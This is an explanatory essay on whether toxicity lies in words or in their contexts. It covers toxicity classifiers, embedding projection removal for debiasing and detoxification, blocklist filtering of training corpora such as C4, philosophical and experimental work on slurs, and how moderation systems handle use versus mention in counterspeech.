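# Whether toxicity belongs to words or to their contexts, and what this means for removing it from language models

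## Toxicity scores, embeddings and the removal of a direction

In research on online discussion and language models, toxicity is language rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a conversation. Whether a post is toxic can depend on what came before it. A moderator who sees only "Keep the hell out" will probably take it for a rude command. But if the post answers another user's question, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", it is a film title and insults nobody. The example comes from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which calls the post being judged the target post and the post it replies to the parent post.

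The words are the same in both cases, but the context differs. Context here means anything outside the judged text that affects its meaning, such as earlier posts, the speaker, the audience and the rules of the community. One view is that toxicity belongs to words, so that "hell" counts against any post that contains it. Another is that it belongs to what someone does with the words in a situation.

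Whether toxicity belongs to words or to their contexts is also an engineering question for language models, the programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some researchers have looked for a fixed direction among those numbers that represents toxicity, so that they can subtract it. They could plausibly find such a direction if toxicity belongs to words, but it is much less clear what a fixed direction would capture if toxicity depends on the situation.

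### From votes to a score

Most of this research shares one definition of toxicity. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) count as toxic anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make someone want to leave a conversation. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, their employer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, uses nearly the same wording for its public scoring service. The definition depends on how a reader reacts, not on a list of words, so the natural way to apply it is to ask readers.

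People have rated two large collections of comments for toxicity. *Wikipedia Talk Labels* holds over 100,000 comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, and several paid online raters judged each one toxic or healthy. Civil Comments holds 1.8 million comments from a comment-hosting company that closed in 2017. Its raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and about 8% of the comments were labelled toxic. Ten people rated each comment, though some had more than a hundred raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). A comment's toxicity score is the share of its raters who called it toxic, from 0 to 1.

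A classifier is a program that learns from labelled comments to score new ones. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, show how the votes enter the training. They asked at least ten raters per Wikipedia comment whether it contained a personal attack, a narrower question than toxicity. Take a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack. One option is to keep only the majority verdict and label the comment (0, 1), meaning "not an attack: 0, attack: 1". The other is to keep the split and label it (0.3, 0.7). The classifier reads the comment as a collection of short runs of letters, makes a prediction, and pays a penalty for missing the label:

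H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. If the label is (0.3, 0.7), the loss is 0.61 when the model predicts 0.7 for "attack" and 0.93 when it predicts 0.95, so training moves the prediction towards 0.7. If the label is (0, 1), the same predictions give losses of 0.36 and 0.05, so training moves the prediction towards 1.

A score of 0.7 can therefore mean two things, depending on the labels. If the classifier was trained on the share of raters who objected, the score means that an estimated 70% of raters would object. If it was trained on majority verdicts, the score means there is an estimated 70% chance that most raters would object. Neither measures severity, so a mild insult that everybody notices can score near 1, and a vicious remark that only some raters understand can score 0.4.

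Wulczyn and colleagues found that vote shares made better training labels than majority verdicts. Training on vote shares raised the rank correlation between their best network's scores and the actual vote shares from 0.59 to 0.68, and even slightly improved its predictions of the majority verdict. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), which is a good reason not to treat the majority verdict as a fact about the comment.

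Context played little part in this. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately gave their classifier only the text of the comment, without the surrounding discussion or the author's record, so that editors and researchers could test it by typing in examples and could use it outside Wikipedia. Xenos and colleagues point out that the original raters for Civil Comments never saw the parent post, so even the human judgements were made without that context.

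Two ready-made scoring tools appear throughout the literature. Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, returns toxicity scores for any text a user submits. It shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify is an open-source library of three classifiers. The content-moderation company Unitary trained them for three public Jigsaw competitions, as Detoxify's makers explain in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*.

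Perspective and Detoxify scores look alike but may measure different things. Perspective's documentation, quoted in a user's question on GitHub, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Detoxify's "original" model was trained on data from the first competition, whose labels TensorFlow describes as majority verdicts of 0 or 1. By the reasoning above, a score from that model is closer to the chance that most raters would object.

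### Text as vectors

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used embeddings with 300 numbers per word, which the program word2vec derived from which words appear near each other in Google News articles. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Differences between vectors can also correspond to relations between words. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

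These are static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so "hell" has the same vector in a command, a film title and a sermon. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produce contextual embeddings. They compute the vector for a word or a whole sentence from its surroundings, so the vector for "hell" changes with the sentence. But these models can only use the text they receive. If a model receives "Keep the hell out" without the parent post, it computes the same vectors whether the phrase is a rude command or a film title.

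A vector can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. A direction is a line through the origin. If v is a vector of length 1 on that line, the dot product h·v gives how far another vector h reaches along it. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding up the results. Several directions together span a subspace. For example, two different directions span a plane.

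Researchers usually find such directions in one of two ways. The first is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the line at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. This method needs no labels, but for the same reason the main line may not have the meaning a researcher hopes for.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and checks whether it passes a threshold. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a linear classifier to tell gender-specific words such as "brother" from all others. They started from 218 gender-specific words, chosen with dictionary definitions and by hand, and the classifier labelled held-out words with about 95% accuracy when both classes counted equally. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can recover the information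 from the vectors, but it doesn't show whether a language model uses that information when it writes.

### Removing a direction

Projection removal subtracts from a vector the part that lies along a chosen direction. For a vector h and a unit vector v, the new vector is

h' = h − (h·v)v

If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The part of h along v is 2.6 times v, or (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it from h leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of h' and v is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so h' is orthogonal (at right angles) to v and has no component left in that direction. To remove a subspace with several orthogonal directions, one subtracts the component along each.

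The operation takes little compute and needs no retraining of the model, but it makes any two vectors that differ only along v identical. For example, (3.6, 1.8), which is h plus one unit of v, also becomes (1.44, −1.08). If v mixes toxicity with something else, such as coarse but friendly talk, the subtraction removes both. Projection removal sets every vector's component along v to zero, whether it was +2 or −2, so vectors end up at the neutral point of the direction and not at its far end.

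### The gender recipe

The best-known use of this operation on language, from 2016, dealt with gender stereotypes rather than insults. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that the arithmetic that pairs "king" with "queen" also pairs "computer programmer" with "homemaker". They wanted to remove the stereotype and keep legitimate differences, such as the one between "king" and "queen".

The researchers began with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, among them "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". For each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences were not all parallel, partly because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is a verb applied to regulations. The researchers therefore ran principal component analysis on the ten differences.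 One component accounted for most of the variation, a far larger share than for ten random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction g.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call the next step neutralising. The algorithm uses projection removal to take out the component along g from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse" or "babysit", then rescales the remainder to length 1. It cannot work out which words ought to be neutral, so they listed gender-specific words to exempt, extended the list with their linear classifier, and treated all other words as neutral. They say the choice is subjective and should ideally suit the application.

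Neutralising alone leaves a problem. "Babysit" may still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the two grandparents differ in more than their component along g. The second step, equalising, replaces whatever the two vectors have outside the gender direction with their average, ν, and then gives them equal and opposite amounts of gender:

grandmother = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

grandfather = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

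Here ‖ν‖ is the length of ν, and the square root keeps both vectors at length 1. Since "babysit" no longer has any component along g, it is now equally close to both. But "grandfather" loses its extra meaning related to regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also built a softer version that preserves more of the original distances, but it removed less of the bias.

To test the result, they generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers about each. Most of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the treatment and in 6% afterwards. The original vectors complete "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the treated ones complete it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. The method worked well for static word vectors by these measures.

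Sentences are harder to debias than words because the number of possible sentences is infinite. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) took ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews, and swapped the gendered words, so that "his fans walked out" also appeared as "her fans walked out". They ran all the versions through BERT and an older model, ELMo, and centred the male and female vectors each on their own average. They then used principal component analysis to find a gender subspace, and subtracted each new sentence's projection onto it. They left out equalising, since nobody can list every sentence that contains "man" together with its counterpart.

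The method rests on their stated hypothesis that one gender subspace serves for all sentences, whatever the topic. Their results were mixed on at least one test, which measures whether male and female names are associated with career or family. Zero means no bias. BERT's score went from 0.477 to −0.096, but in a copy of BERT already adapted to judging film reviews, the score moved further from zero, from 0.036 to −0.109.

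Projection removal is still used for both words and sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods, includes both versions and notes that the removed subspace usually has one dimension.

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings*, applied the same approach to toxicity. Instead of swapping "he" and "she", they paired each toxic sentence with a copy in which a blank replaced the offensive words, such as "idiot" in "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think". They had to construct the pairs this way partly because an insult has no standard polite counterpart in the way that "he" has "she". The rest of the procedure closely follows that of Liang and colleagues. It takes the differences between sentence vectors, applies principal component analysis to them and removes the projection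 onto the resulting subspace.

### Two meanings of "debiasing"

The word "debiasing" causes some confusion because researchers use it for two different tasks. Wang and colleagues use "toxic bias" for a model's tendency towards toxic language, which it picks up from its training text, and they aim to remove the toxic content from the model's internal representations. Other researchers use the same phrase for a fault in toxicity detectors, which score harmless comments too high when they mention certain groups. Correcting this fault in a detector does not make a language model less toxic.

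AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic. The probability was 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman".

The cause is the training data. In Civil Comments, raters judged 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality to be toxic, against 8% of all comments, because people attack this group so often. A classifier that treats the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity will therefore be right more often than one that ignores it, so training reinforces that shortcut. The shortcut amounts to a crude version of the view that toxicity belongs to words, learned from how often the word appears in toxic comments.

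Borkan and colleagues measured the fault as the rate at which a toxic comment from the rest of the data gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that mentions the group. Random scores would give a rate of 0.5. For simple test sentences with the word "homosexual", the rate was 0.43 with the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, which means it scored the harmless sentence higher more than half the time. Jigsaw then added harmless comments containing such words to the training data, and the rate was 0.91 with a later version. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in short ones.

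Wang and colleagues' method for removing toxicity also depends on a toxicity classifier. They used it to choose which words to blank out when building their sentence pairs, and they picked one whose training data mentioned minority groups in harmless comments as well as toxic ones. If the classifier had labelled "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic, the pairs would have differed in those words too, and the toxic direction would have included that difference. Subtracting the direction would then have removed some information about mentions of these groups from the model's representations, along with the insults.

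## The view that toxicity belongs to words

Slurs are the best evidence for the view that toxicity belongs to words. A slur is a word that disparages people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Most slurs have a neutral counterpart, an ordinary word for the same people. "Gay" is one of these ordinary words, and a classifier that counts it against a comment makes a mistake, because the word is not an insult. Calling someone by a slur is insulting and using its neutral counterpart is not, even when the speaker, the audience and the occasion are the same. Since only the word has changed, it is natural to attribute the insult to the word.

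### What a slur carries

Some philosophers and linguists think that the word expresses something derogatory. Others, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* calls deflationists, deny this and explain the offence in some other way.

In *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008), the philosopher Christopher Hom argues that derogation is part of a slur's literal meaning. Roughly, "Leo is an S", where S is a slur for Gs, means "Leo is a G and despicable because of it". The exact content depends on the stereotypes and discriminatory practices that a society directs at the group, so speakers can say something vile without having the stereotype in mind. As Tenchini (2021) summarises in *Words in Motion*, Hom and Robert May later concluded that because nobody is despicable for being a G, the slur is true of nobody, and "Leo is an S" is false whoever Leo is.

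In *The expressive dimension* (2007), the linguist Christopher Potts separates the feeling a word expresses from what it describes. He discusses words such as "damn" and "bastard", which change the emotional setting of a conversation as soon as someone utters them, though speakers struggle to explain what they mean. "That bastard John is late" describes John as late and also expresses a feeling about him. Someone who answers "that's false" disputes only that he is late. If slurs work the same way, "Leo is an S", where S is a slur for members of group G, states that Leo is a G and separately expresses contempt for Gs.

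Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore reject both ideas in *Slurring Words* (2013). They hold that S means exactly what G means, and that S offends because it is forbidden and anyone who utters it breaks the ban. On their account, even "'S' means S" is offensive, though it gives no information about anybody. They also point out that two slurs for the same group can differ greatly in force. Hom's view has difficulty explaining this, since the same racism underlies both words, but a ban can easily be stricter for one word than for another.

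### One sentence in four frames

The main linguistic evidence comes from embedding, which means placing a sentence inside a larger one. An ordinary accusation loses its force this way. "Leo is not a thief" withdraws the charge, "Is Leo a thief?" leaves it open, "If Leo is a thief, he has hidden the money" only supposes it, and "Gianni said that Leo is a thief" leaves it to Gianni. Slurs seem to behave differently:

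- **Negation:** "Leo is not an S." The speaker denies that Leo belongs to the group, but a G who overhears the remark still has reason to feel insulted.
- **Question:** "Is Leo an S?" The speaker claims nothing about Leo. Answering "no" settles the question about him and leaves the contempt for Gs unchallenged.
- **Conditional:** "If Leo is an S, he knows the answer." Leo may turn out not to be a G, and the contempt does not depend on whether he is.
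- **Report:** "Gianni said that Leo is an S." Here intuitions divide. Gianni may have used the slur, or he may have said "G" and the reporter may have swapped in the slur.

Potts's theory easily explains the first three frames, because "not" and "if" operate on the description and don't affect the expressive part. Sauerland (2007) writes in *Beyond Unpluggability*, a reply to Potts, that a speaker who says "that damn bastard John" conveys a low opinion of John however deep in the sentence the phrase sits. In a report, Potts attributes the contempt to the reporter by default, but tone of voice or quotation marks can show that it is Gianni's.

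For Anderson and Lepore, using a slur in any of the four frames breaks the ban, and the reporter is always to blame. The test is hardest for Hom, because if the contempt is part of the slur's literal meaning, "Leo is not an S" should deny it along with everything else. Hom accepts this and says that a speaker really derogates someone only by applying the slur to them. He attributes listeners' reactions to the other frames to discomfort at a taboo word and the suspicion that anyone who chooses it shares the attitude behind it.

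### What raters found offensive

For years the evidence consisted of theorists' own intuitions. In *Slurs and Negation*, Carrus and Panzeri (2016) tested the four frames on 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated the offensiveness of 32 single words from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely): eight slurs, their eight neutral counterparts, eight general insults such as "idiot", and eight harmless words such as "cyclist". They then read sentences with the same words in the four frames, imagined overhearing strangers say them, and rated how offensive each speaker had been.

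| Where the word appeared | Slurs | General insults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| Question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Conditional | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| Report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| Negation | 3.05 | 2.19 |

Slurs kept nearly all their force in questions and conditionals, as one would expect from the word-based theories of Potts and of Anderson and Lepore. They lost some of it in reports. The result for negation was surprising, because most theorists had treated negation as the clearest case of a slur keeping its force.

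Carrus and Panzeri suspected that the students had taken "Leo is not an S" as an objection to the word, as in "Leo is not an S, he is gay". They asked another 100 students to continue negated sentences. After a slur, 33% of the continuations did not deny that the person belonged to the group, and for three of the slurs the share was between 40% and 49%. This reading probably accounts for part of the drop.

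The results for general insults limit what the test can show. "Idiot" doesn't disparage a whole people, yet it stayed as offensive in questions and conditionals as the slurs did. Staying offensive in those two frames therefore can't show that slurs have a special kind of meaning. Negation separates slurs from general insults better. "Leo is not an idiot" spares the only person under attack, while "Leo is not an S" still disparages the Gs, which fits the higher score for slurs. The comparison with single words is also loose, since the students rated a word in one part and a speaker in the other.

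*How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) made a closer comparison in three online studies in Italian, using the same 1-to-7 scale. In the pilot study, people rated 30 slurs, 22 neutral labels and 20 general insults, each presented alone. They rated slurs as more offensive than insults, a difference that the 2016 experiment, which used fewer words, had not found. The first main study put the words into sentences of the form "X is a P", where X is a name, and the order reversed. Slurs were rated less offensive in a sentence than alone, insults were rated more offensive, and calling Peter a jerk was rated worse than calling him by a slur.

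The same researchers noted in an earlier conference abstract, *That's what he said* (2018), that no theory of slurs had predicted this. They suggest that a slur in a sentence also gives information about the person's group, whereas an insult only insults. Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to give each word a fixed amount of toxicity, because the words' ranking changed when they were put into even a very simple sentence.

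The second main study used 104 test sentences, half in direct speech ("X is a P", said by Y) and half in reports ("Y said that X is a P", said by Z). Reporting made both slurs and insults less offensive, but not harmless. Cepollaro and colleagues count this against Anderson and Lepore, who hold that the reporter breaks the same ban as the original speaker. A ban that is milder for reports would fit the ratings, but then the offence depends partly on what the speaker is doing with the word. The result doesn't directly support Hom either. He can attribute the remaining offence to discomfort, but the ratings measured only offensiveness, so they don't separate discomfort from derogation.

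A follow-up, *Slurs in quarantine* (2024), also tested quotation. It compared the plain sentence with full direct quotation (X said: "Y is an S"), partial quotation (X said that Y is "an S") and indirect speech without quotation marks (X said that Y is an S). All three reduced the offence without removing it. For slurs, though not for insults, the version without quotation marks was more offensive than full direct quotation. Cepollaro and colleagues think speakers use the marks to distance themselves from the slur. The slur is the same in both versions, so the word alone cannot account for the difference.

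### Meaning, ban or history

A word that still offends when embedded in a question or conditional need not do so because of its meaning. People would also wince at an embedded word with no derogatory content but a terrible reputation. The embedding test shows that the offence doesn't behave like an ordinary claim, but social convention would explain that about as well as a second layer of meaning.

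The ban is an unsatisfying explanation, however, because people usually forbid a word when something is already wrong with it, and they forbid swear words as well as slurs. Lepore himself has since changed his view, as his Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022) shows. He and Una Stojnić now attribute the offence to particular sounds and spellings, which have picked up bad associations through their history. They develop this theory in the book *Inflammatory Language* and summarise it in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (2025).

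*A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (Antony, 2025), a reply to that book, is the most recent defence of the view that the offence lies in the word itself. Antony agrees that S means no more than G, and she also drops the ban. She argues that a word's history makes it a slur. Typically, outsiders gave the group the name while oppressing it, and people who approve of the oppression have kept using it. Listeners take offence because they recognise a word with that history, often regardless of what the speaker intends.

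Antony's theory explains how people can use slurs without knowing that they are slurs. She once worked at a racially mixed summer camp in Massachusetts, where angry Black eight-year-olds called her a slur for white people. Some angry white children called her the N-word, though she is white. She thinks they had picked it up as an all-purpose insult. The children had not learned whom the word targets, but it could still have hurt a Black child who heard them.

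Antony also points to words whose acceptability changes. In a 1968 *Newsweek* poll, more than two-thirds of Black Americans preferred the name "Negro". By 1974 a majority preferred "Black", and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press dropped the older word during the 1970s. The older word referred to the same people throughout, so a change of meaning is a poor explanation. On this account toxicity belongs to words, but only at a given time and in a given society, so a list of offensive words can go out of date.

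The dispute between Antony and her opponents over sounds and spellings matters in practice because software that looks for bad words matches spellings. Stojnić and Lepore can explain why an innocent word that resembles a slur may also sting. Antony answers with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom a New York policeman stopped for lighting his pipe on the way out of the subway. The policeman said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer heard an obscenity and took him in, and a colleague had to come and explain Kant's ethics to the police. Learning which word Morgenbesser had said could have removed that particular insult, even though the sound was the same.

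Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, argues against the same theory with two examples. Racists have used "Monday" as a code word for the N-word, although the two sound nothing alike. A common Mandarin word meaning "that" sounds like the N-word but is unrelated to it. A program that matched spellings or sounds would miss the coded use of "Monday" and might well flag the Mandarin word.

There is good evidence that some words offend even when nobody applies them to anyone. The evidence does not settle whether the offence comes from a word's meaning, a ban on it or its history, but a language model could learn to associate the word with offence in any of these cases, because all three affect where the word appears in text. The stronger claim, that a word adds the same offence to every sentence, conflicts with the ratings for negation and reports.

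### Word lists and the C4 filter

Engineers apply the word-based view with a blocklist, which excludes any text containing a listed word. It requires no training data and hardly any computing power. Anyone can read the list, find the word that excluded a particular page and get the same result next year. A classifier offers none of this by default, and a scoring service can shut down, as Perspective is about to. Even people who disagree about which words belong on a blocklist can agree on whether a page contains one of them.

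A well-known case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) describes how its makers produced it from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed lines that were very short or lacked end punctuation, and pages that were very short, contained placeholder text or were not confidently identified as English. They also removed every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

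The last rule ignores how often the word occurs and what the rest of the page is about. One match removes everything, which is hard on long documents. Suppose that a listed word turns up harmlessly once in every 100,000 words, independently of the words around it. The chance that a document of n words contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This is about 0.5% for a page of 500 words and about 39% for a document of 50,000 words, although the longer document's language is no worse.

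To see what the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues made a version of C4 with every other filter applied. They clustered a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only about 31% fell in mostly sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list also removed about 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% for White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. Part of the problem is that the filter treats every use of a spelling alike, whether it is an obscenity, a medical term or a friendly word within a community.

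Later corpora still use lists, but less bluntly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that at first checks only web addresses. It blocks 4.6 million domains and scores the remaining addresses by the listed words they contain, giving worse words more weight. The filter runs before any expensive processing, so it saves money as well as removing unwanted pages.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked a whole website if the share of its pages with a forbidden expression exceeded 0.005. The researchers adjusted this threshold by hand to catch as much harmful text as possible, knowing that they would also block many harmless sites. They still had 173 million pages. With that much text, a crude list can be a reasonable choice, but it is a poor measure of how toxic any one page is, and the harmless pages it removes may come disproportionately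 from some communities.

Lists also miss a lot of toxic text. They can't contain slurs that haven't been coined yet, a constant difficulty with Chinese internet slang, and they have no entry for "Monday". Adding new words helps with coinages until people invent the next one, but it doesn't help with insults made of ordinary words. "Go back to where you came from" can be vicious when said to an immigrant, though every word in it is harmless. A list could include the whole phrase, but it would then also catch a hiking guide that uses it to direct lost walkers.

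## The view that toxicity belongs to how words are used

"Go back to where you came from" can be a direction in a hiking guide or an insult, so its toxicity seems to come from how the speaker uses it. The word "slur" fits this view because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is both a noun for a kind of word and a verb for something people do to each other, which they can do without language. People can also utter a slur without slurring anybody, for example when a witness tells a court what an attacker shouted.

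On this view, judging a post means judging an act, which requires knowing whether the author used the words or only mentioned them, what the author implied, and who was speaking to whom. A list of words does not contain this information. Different people also judge the same post differently, which raises the harder question of whether a post can be toxic except by somebody's standards.

### Use and mention

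Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit. Someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions the word, to talk about the word itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, take their definition from earlier work in computational linguistics: words in a sentence are a mention if they refer to a property of those same words, such as their spelling or who said them. Quoting another person therefore counts as mention. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language.)

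The distinction matters for counterspeech, which answers hateful or false statements and often has to repeat them. "Jews are born greedy" is hate speech, but someone who traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes repeats the same four words to reject the claim. A filter that removes both statements also silences the person objecting to the hate speech.

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish using words from mentioning them. They assembled 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation, much of it about COVID-19 vaccines, were partly real social media posts and partly written by recruited volunteers or paid writers. The longest phrase shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words, and the researchers checked by hand that the statements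 used the shared words and the replies mentioned them.

The models first classified each text as using or mentioning the harmful language. GPT-4, which made the fewest errors overall, classified 20% of the mentions in replies to hate speech as uses, and 23% of those in replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, misclassified only 7% of the hate-related mentions but 20% of the uses.

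The second task was the one moderators care about, deciding whether a text is hate speech or misinformation. These were some of the results for hate speech:

| System | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |

GPT-4 flagged fewer replies than it had mistaken for uses, so it sometimes reached the right verdict despite misclassifying the reply. But the two errors tended to occur together. Across both topics, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had classified as uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. The first error may not have caused the second, since some replies may be harder to judge in both respects. The hate speech figures are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 8.6 percentage points either way on the 20% for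 mentions.

Some of the errors look like reactions to single words. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the counterspeech that concerned Jews but only about 1% of the counterspeech that concerned women. It also wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of those that did not, even though quotation marks are the standard sign of a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially harsh.

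The researchers then explained to GPT-4 the distinction between using and mentioning language, and told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. This cut the share of counterspeech flagged as hate from 8.9% to 5.4%. Giving it a few examples without the explanation cut the share to 5.0%. Combining the explanation and examples with a request to reason step by step, starting with whether the text used or mentioned the language, worked best and cut the share to 1.6%. GPT-4 still caught 77.6% of the real hate speech, down from 80.0%. For misinformation, the false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 could evidently draw the distinction much of the time but did not reliably apply it without being told to.

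GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so these rates are out of date. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Perspective, by sending them over five million queries in 2024. They examined a sample of the false alarms by hand and found that counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of the sample for each service. That is a modest share, though it depends on how much counterspeech the test data contained.

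Mentioning offensive language rather than using it does not always make it acceptable. The counterspeech that Gligorić and colleagues print repeats claims, and a claim loses most of its force when the speaker attributes it to somebody else and rejects it. Slurs keep more of their force. In the Italian ratings by Cepollaro and colleagues, slurs were less offensive when quoted, but still offensive, and many people avoid the N-word even when they are only discussing it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptability of mentioning some slurs is disputed, and that people can disguise harassment as counterspeech.

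When a post mentions toxic language rather than using it, the post itself usually contains the clues, such as the phrase "the charge that". A classifier that reads only the target post can get these cases right if it takes in the whole sentence. Other cases depend on information outside the post.

### Insults without insulting words

In a Wikipedia discussion, one user called a third person's arguments perfect and told an opponent, "you're inherently stupid". Somebody replied, "Great argument!" *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the replies that are hard to judge without the parent post. It is praise when read on its own, but almost certainly sarcasm when read after the insult. Recognizing the sarcasm doesn't settle whether the reply is toxic, and many people would call it restrained, but nobody can judge its toxicity from those two words alone.

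A reader works out the sarcasm in steps. An insult is obviously not a great argument, so the author cannot mean the words literally. The author presumably had a point, most likely that the argument was terrible. The philosopher Paul Grice called a message inferred in this way an implicature. The reader cannot start this reasoning without the parent post, which shows that the "argument" was an insult.

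In another example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, one user asked, "But what if the user is a lesbian?", and the reply began "Pigs Are People Too". Raters called the reply toxic only when they saw the question. Context can also have the opposite effect. When someone worried that a flame above a gay pride emblem might be misread, another user asked, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Raters called this toxic only when they did not know it was a question about how to read an icon.

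Readers can understand other implications without seeing a parent post, but they need knowledge of the world. Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence from ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about minorities, which says that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no race, but anyone who knows that melanin darkens skin can see what it means. A language model, unlike a word list, can in principle learn that from its training text.

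The services in the 2024 audit did badly on ToxiGen. OpenAI's missed 33% of the hateful statements and Perspective missed 75%, although Perspective missed only 21% of the toxic posts in a balanced sample from Civil Comments, where the hostility is more explicit. Perspective was better at distinguishing implied hate from harmless statements than the 75% suggests. When a hateful and a harmless statement were drawn at random from ToxiGen, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, but most of the hateful statements fell below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them and raised more false alarms.

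Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the scores. Friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful statements pass as harmless. In counterspeech, harsh words cause the opposite error by making harmless posts look hateful. Both errors are what one would expect from a system that relies too heavily on individual words.

### Reclaimed slurs

Even a complete transcript of a conversation may not show how a slur in it is being used. "Queer" was long an insult, but many of the people it targeted now use it to describe themselves. People who reclaim a slur this way can use it to express solidarity, while the same sentence may express contempt when an outsider says it.

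Theories that attribute the offence to the word need an additional mechanism to explain this. That includes theories that assign slurs no derogatory meaning, such as Anderson and Lepore's, which attributes the offence to a ban on the word. Jeshion (2026) observes that theories based on taboo or bad associations still treat the slur itself as the main source of the offence.

Bianchi (2014), in *Slurs and appropriation*, explains reclaimed slurs as echoes. She takes the idea from relevance theory, an account of communication that treats irony in the same way. If a friend promises sunshine and it pours, you might say "Lovely weather", repeating the forecast to make fun of it. Similarly, a gay man who greets his friends with a slur repeats the way homophobes talk and makes it plain that he rejects their attitude.

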